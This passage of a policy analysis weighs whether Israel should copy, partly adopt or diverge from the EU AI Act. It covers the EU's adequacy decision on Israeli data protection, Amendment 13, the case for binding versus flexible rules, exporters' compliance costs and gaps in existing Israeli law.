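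The CV-screening firm would therefore be exempt as long as it only stored and ranked applications on the Berlin employer's instructions. If it kept the CVs for its own purposes, such as improving its software, the regulations could apply. Applicants in Tel Aviv would then gain the same rights, but only if the firm stored their CVs in the same database as the European CVs. The committee's compromise reduced the inequality but did not end it, and it gave companies a reason to store European data separately.

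Aridor Hershkovitz objects to making legal protection depend on databases at all. In modern data processing, she writes, the "database" is a fiction that exists only because the law requires it. Her argument is about the whole Privacy Protection Law, which she thinks should protect all personal data, whether or not it is in a database. Her objection applies especially to a rule that makes one person's rights depend on whose data is stored with theirs.

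#### The renewal and Amendment 13

On 15 January 2024 the Commission renewed the adequacy status of Israel and ten other countries and territories. It found that Israel had significantly strengthened its privacy framework since 2011. According to Aridor Hershkovitz, Israel's promise to pass Amendment 13 also influenced the talks. The Constitution Committee was still debating the amendment at the time, and the Knesset passed it that August.

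Civil society groups objected to the renewal in a letter published as Statewatch's *EU-Israel data agreement rings alarm bells*. They reminded the Commission that it had to apply the conditions from the *Schrems* judgments, including when data moves on from Israel to other countries. The Commission later responded to further calls to reassess Israel by saying that it could propose to amend, suspend or repeal the decision if protection weakened, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission ignores calls to reassess Israel data adequacy*.

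The Library of Congress' *Israel* (2025) describes Amendment 13 as aligning the country's privacy protections with EU standards, but Aridor Hershkovitz concludes that it did not raise them to the European level, mainly because it kept the rule on consent and gave people few new rights. Her account is more convincing on this point because it compares the substantive rules and not just the regulator's powers.

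The Justice Ministry has promised the missing reform for years. Aridor Hershkovitz recounts that in 2020 it announced that a bill on legal grounds and individual rights would follow within months. Dvash (2024) reports in *Overview of Amendment No. 13 to the Israeli Privacy Law* that ministry officials were still describing such an amendment as in advanced drafting in 2024. No comprehensive draft had appeared when Aridor Hershkovitz published her study in March 2026.

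She also proposes that Israel apply its rules to companies abroad, as the EU does. As under the GDPR, the Privacy Protection Law would in some circumstances apply to Israelis' data overseas, so that companies could not avoid it by moving the data to a country with weaker rules. Certain foreign companies would have to keep a representative in Israel, much as the AI Act requires Israeli exporters to keep one in the EU. She adds that this should not drive foreign competitors out of the Israeli market. Her proposals would let the Privacy Protection Authority share evidence with regulators abroad, and she cites the Cambridge Analytica affair, which exposed the data of about 47,000 Israeli Facebook users.

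### No adequacy decision for AI

Israel changed its data protection law partly to keep a benefit that the EU could withdraw. The AI Act offers no such benefit, because it has no procedure for the Commission to declare another country's AI law adequate and so relieve that country's companies of their duties. Even if the Knesset copied the Act word for word, the Israeli firm would still need a representative, a CE marking and an EU registration to sell its CV-screening software in Berlin once the high-risk duties apply.

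The adequacy decision makes it easier to transfer data to Israel, but an Israeli company that offers services to people in the EU must still comply with the GDPR.

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU may be authorised to assess high-risk systems for the European market. An Israeli medical device manufacturer could then have its product checked closer to home, but against the same European requirements. The CV-screening firm would not benefit, because it can already do its own assessment.

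## Should Israel align with the EU or diverge?

Copying the AI Act would not ease Israel's access to the European market, so the case for alignment depends mainly on a law's effects inside Israel. Supporters think such a law would protect Israelis and prepare Israeli firms for rules they have to meet in Europe anyway. The government prefers to let each regulator act in its own field. The two sides are closer than this suggests, since the government wants its rules to be compatible with foreign ones and its critics aren't asking Israel to copy the Act.

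### The case for a binding law

In their December 2022 opinion, which Aridor Hershkovitz did not sign, Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues largely accepted the ethical principles in the ministry's draft policy but objected that companies could ignore them. Companies have a commercial reason to follow some principles, because customers want reliable and secure products. But a company that sells credit scores may have little commercial reason to uphold equality by checking whether its model discriminates. If the model is a black box, the people it scores may never find out, and voluntary rules would then not protect them when they most need it.

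Whether a company stops selling facial recognition to the police depends largely on the rest of its business. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or suspended these sales in 2020, which they could afford to do because they were large and had many other products. Clearview AI depended on the technology and kept selling it. BuzzFeed News found in 2021 that police in at least 24 countries had used Clearview's product.

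The four signatories also argued that general principles such as "the human at the centre" are not enough to decide which uses to forbid. Some uses may violate rights too severely to allow, while others may rest on immature science. That October, Britain's information commissioner had warned about an example of the second kind, purported emotion-recognition software. The signatories suggested that a ban could end once the evidence improved, which partly answers the objection that legislation freezes a technology at an early stage.

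They also feared that Israel would become a "backyard" where companies develop and test tools that other countries prohibit. They conceded that a lower standard might encourage innovation, but not necessarily the kind Israel wants. Israel had already hosted one such industry. Israeli firms sold binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on market prices, to investors abroad until the Knesset made the business a crime.

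The opinion's main research evidence for this fear comes from medicine. In a 2022 article in *Frontiers in Medicine*, Yom-Tov and Ofran linked new data protection laws in the EU and California to clinical trials moving to countries with fewer protections. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues saw no reason to expect AI to be different.

The association does not prove that the laws caused the move, since companies also choose trial sites for their cost and how quickly hospitals can recruit patients. California's law took effect in January 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted trials around the world, so its effect is hard to isolate. Software is easier to move than a trial that needs hospitals, which strengthens the comparison with AI. But a firm that tests high-risk software only on Israelis may not be able to sell it in Europe, because the AI Act requires data that suit the place where the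 system will be used. The backyard argument is plausible, but the trials are weak evidence of how large the effect would be for AI.

#### Harmony without identical law

Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues wanted Israeli law to be in harmony with foreign law, though not necessarily identical. Exporters have to meet foreign standards whatever Israeli law requires. They argued that Israelis deserve no less protection than foreigners, even when a product is sold only in Israel. They thought it close to absurd to satisfy Europe while keeping lower standards at home, as the Justice Ministry's 2022 draft on European data would have done.

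Their proposal for live biometric identification shows how compatible laws can still differ. They would have allowed it only for national security, and only when security bodies needed it and used it proportionately. The final EU Act is looser because it makes exceptions for the police and does not cover national security.

The signatories wanted a narrow security exemption because the Israeli government had used a counter-terrorism tool to trace infections during the pandemic. They also cited a March 2020 report in the newspaper TheMarker that the Health Ministry had joined with the spyware company NSO to score citizens' chances of infection. A broad exemption could let such tools spread into civilian life.

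They also asked the government to move the work on AI legislation to the Justice Ministry, because the science ministry's job is to promote industry. They accepted soft law only as a way to stay flexible while the government drafted a statute.

#### The argument from small companies

Shwartz Altshuler added an economic argument in July 2024, days before the AI Act entered into force. In CTech's *Man vs. Machine*, she said Israel's approach had been to reject the European model "and in practice, to do nothing". Israeli firms would have to follow European rules to sell in Europe, so she thought it better to adopt at least some of them early and thoughtfully than later under pressure. Domestic rules would mainly ease the burden on start-ups and small companies.

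Aridor Hershkovitz acknowledged that compliance is expensive and often hinders innovation, especially in small firms, and she expected lawyers and consultants to profit from the Act. She also accepted that parts of it might be irrelevant within a few years because it was written ahead of the technology. But she pointed out that most of its duties apply only to high-risk products and giant companies, and that governments had suffered serious consequences from waiting to regulate social networks, privacy and cybersecurity.

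### The case for flexible rules

Israel has more to lose than most countries from a mistake in technology regulation. High-tech's share of its economy is nearly twice its share in the United States, according to IAPP. In its October 2022 draft, the science ministry acknowledged risks ranging from cyberattacks to discrimination in automated decisions. But it worried that unjustified intervention would harm innovation, and it thought legislation premature because nobody yet knew which uses of AI would require which changes to the law. Britain had set out a similar approach that July.

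Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues conceded that sectoral regulation has advantages. A regulator who knows the field can write more precise rules, and the people affected can more easily take part. In their two American examples, New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited for bias, and Illinois requires them to tell applicants when AI assesses their video interviews. Both rules are binding, so Israel could choose sectoral regulation over a general AI law without making the rules voluntary.

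Israel's small market strengthens the government's case, because a developer that dislikes the rules can more easily leave out a country of about ten million people than the whole EU. CTech reported in 2024 that Meta would withhold its advanced future models from the EU, and that Apple would withhold Apple Intelligence, because of regulatory uncertainty. These examples are weaker evidence about the AI Act than they appear, because Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and launched Apple Intelligence in the EU the following spring.

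Industry's claims about cost come from people with an interest in lighter rules. Andreas Cleve, the chief executive of the Danish start-up Corti, told the Financial Times that compliance could cost a company of fifty employees a six-figure sum. He called the law a good idea but objected to its effect on small companies. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Google and Microsoft, said European firms would hire lawyers while the rest of the world hired programmers. Both spoke before any of the Act's duties applied, so their claims were forecasts.

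The government has lately talked more about building AI capacity than about legal protection. The national programme it approved in June 2026 aims to make Israel a world leader in AI, according to Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026). The country's AI chief, Erez Askal, has warned that Israel must build its own AI capabilities and data centres to keep its independence, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*. Neither goal rules out an AI law, but a government that thinks it is behind will probably be reluctant to add duties for Israeli developers.

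### Partial alignment

Israel could also adopt the parts of European law it needs most and leave the rest to its own regulators. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues recommended combining general and sectoral rules, with the European bans as a minimum. The government wants to stay compatible with international rules, which would allow part of this approach.

Even if Israel passed no general AI law, the signatories wanted it to start updating its existing laws on copyright, privacy, evidence and public procurement. Procurement may be the easiest place to begin. A condition in state tenders, such as a test for bias, would bind only companies that chose to bid. But because the state is a major buyer of software, the condition would also give suppliers a reason to meet the same standard in products they sell to everyone else.

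In September 2024, Israel signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, as did the EU. The convention sets general obligations and gives each country considerable freedom in how it applies them to private companies. These obligations don't bind Israel until it also ratifies the convention.

Partial alignment that copied only the EU's bans would leave out decisions about loans and jobs, which affect more Israelis than banned practices such as social scoring. The EU covers these everyday decisions through its high-risk duties, which are the most expensive part of the Act to copy. If Israel leaves these decisions to sectoral regulators, it risks the problems the signatories described: regulators may contradict one another over the same technology, some uses may go unregulated, and some regulators know much less about technology than others.

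### Aridor Hershkovitz on the Act's gaps

Aridor Hershkovitz has criticised the AI Act in work on smart glasses, which can record and identify people and add digital images to what the wearer sees. *IPPSO* (Shwartz Altshuler, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report she co-wrote, concludes that the Act falls short on this technology. According to the report, the Act focuses too heavily on biometric data, although software can also influence people through their preferences and past behaviour. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, but not in shops, streets or homes. The report also considers the Act's definition of manipulation too narrow, because it focuses on weaknesses such as age or poverty, while anyone can be vulnerable during grief or stress.

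The last criticism is partly overstated. Article 5 also bans deliberately manipulative techniques aimed at people with no particular vulnerability, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. An advertisement that nudges a grieving shopper towards a purchase would probably still be legal.

That November, she and three of her co-authors returned to the subject in *Governing phygital spaces* (Shwartz Altshuler, Aridor Hershkovitz and colleagues, 2025), which calls the EU's framework "comprehensive yet fragmented". Aridor Hershkovitz drew up a table matching the events of a short story about a shopping mall full of smart glasses to the legal rules that applied. The team then ran role-playing workshops in Germany and Israel. They concluded from the discussions that governments have long regulated surveillance by companies and the state, but not by private individuals,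 such as a stranger who uses facial recognition to look up a passer-by. They propose ways to refuse such identification that would complement existing law, not replace it.

Neither text addresses whether Israel should adopt the AI Act. Both call for more protection than the Act provides, so they do not support a purely voluntary approach. They also imply that a country that copied the Act would copy its gaps. In privacy law, Aridor Hershkovitz has argued for European rules adapted to Israeli conditions, but she does not extend that conclusion to the AI Act in these works, and her colleagues' views cannot be assumed to be hers.

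### Would an Israeli law lower exporters' costs?

An Israeli law could not remove exporters' obligations under EU law, so it would help them only indirectly. Israeli regulators could publish guidance in Hebrew and answer questions, and more local lawyers and engineers would learn the rules. A start-up would also build logging and documentation into its product before its first European sale. These savings are plausible, and Shwartz Altshuler's argument depends on them.

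But firms that sell only in Israel would have new costs. Suppose that meeting the rules costs every firm the same, that a share *x* of firms export to the EU, and that an identical Israeli law would cut each firm's cost by a share *s*. Without the law, only exporters pay. With it, everyone pays, but each pays less. The industry's total bill then falls only if:

s > 1 − x

If 60% of the firms exported to the EU, the law would have to cut the cost of compliance by more than 40% to save the industry money overall, which is a lot to expect from guidance and experience. Exporters would gain from any saving, so Shwartz Altshuler could be right about exporting start-ups even if the law raised costs for the industry as a whole. The law's other justification would have to be the protection it gave people in Israel, which the formula leaves out.

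If Israel does legislate, exporters would be better off with the EU's definitions and with documents that satisfy both Israeli and European authorities. The law firm White & Case notes that international businesses subject to several AI laws may have to follow the strictest definition of AI. An Israeli exporter that already uses the EU's definition would gain nothing from a slightly different Israeli one, and would have to check its products twice.

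No one can yet measure these savings, because the EU's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. The GDPR is only a rough guide, since the trouble Israeli start-ups had with it doesn't show how much a similar Israeli law would have saved them.

### Does soft law protect people in Israel?

Defenders of Israel's approach base their case largely on binding law. Vered Zlaikha, who heads the AI practice at the law firm Lipa Meir, said at a roundtable her firm hosted that existing rules, such as privacy and anti-discrimination law, already impose requirements on companies that use AI (CTech, *Vered Zlaikha on challenges, risk management, and regulation*).

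Amendment 13 strengthened that protection. Organisations must notify the Privacy Protection Authority if they hold sensitive data on more than 100,000 people, and they can ask it for a preliminary opinion before starting a new project, according to IAPP's *Israel marks a new era in privacy law*. A hospital could ask whether a planned AI tool would break privacy law before putting any patient's data into it.

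Existing laws would protect Israelis just as well without the government's AI policy. The policy adds principles, and even its status within government was weak at first. In December 2023 the science minister said he would seek a government decision to give it formal status, but the government had not approved one when the Israel Tech Policy Institute published its primer. The main question is therefore how much harm existing law does not cover.

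An employer in Tel Aviv might want to use software that infers job applicants' emotions from video interviews. This is illegal in the EU. In Israel, privacy law would require the employer to tell applicants what data it collects and get their consent, which most people who want the job will give. Equality law would apply if the software put a protected group at a disadvantage. If the software were unreliable for everyone, neither law would clearly forbid it, and a good candidate could be rejected because it misread a facial expression.

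The 2023 policy doesn't cover the state. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues objected to this gap in the draft, since public bodies may use AI to allocate benefits, assess taxes and enforce the law. Israeli courts can review such decisions, but usually only after a decision has harmed someone who can afford to challenge it.

Advocates of legislation have the stronger argument here, because existing law gives Israelis substantial protection against discrimination and misuse of data, but little against unreliable systems or uses of AI they don't know about. A general statute could fill this gap. Binding rules for hiring, credit and public services would also fill much of it, if regulators have the power to make such rules and use it.

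### Is the EU model stable enough to copy?

Kai Zenner, a parliamentary aide who helped draft the AI Act, told the Financial Times in 2024 that it was "quite vague". He said lawmakers short of time had left many points open, and called the result "a shot in the dark". In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which supports his criticism. If the Knesset had copied the Act in 2024 with its original dates, Israeli firms would have faced those duties in August 2026, before their European competitors and without the technical standards both needed.

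The rest of the Act has been more stable. Its bans and its duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes took effect on time, and the Digital Omnibus added two more bans. If Israel had copied the 2021 proposal's ban on social scoring, as the IDI opinion recommended, its ban would now be narrower than the EU's, but Israel would not have imposed a duty that the EU later dropped. The bans and disclosure duties are the safest parts to copy, and they cost most companies much less than the high-risk duties.

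For high-risk systems, Israel has good reason to wait for the European standards before it writes detailed technical requirements. Meanwhile, it could decide which uses to cover and which regulator would be responsible for each. The Knesset could also pass a law that adopts the EU's requirements, including any later amendments. Such a law would stay current with the EU's rules, but it would let European legislators change the duties of Israeli companies without a vote in the Knesset.
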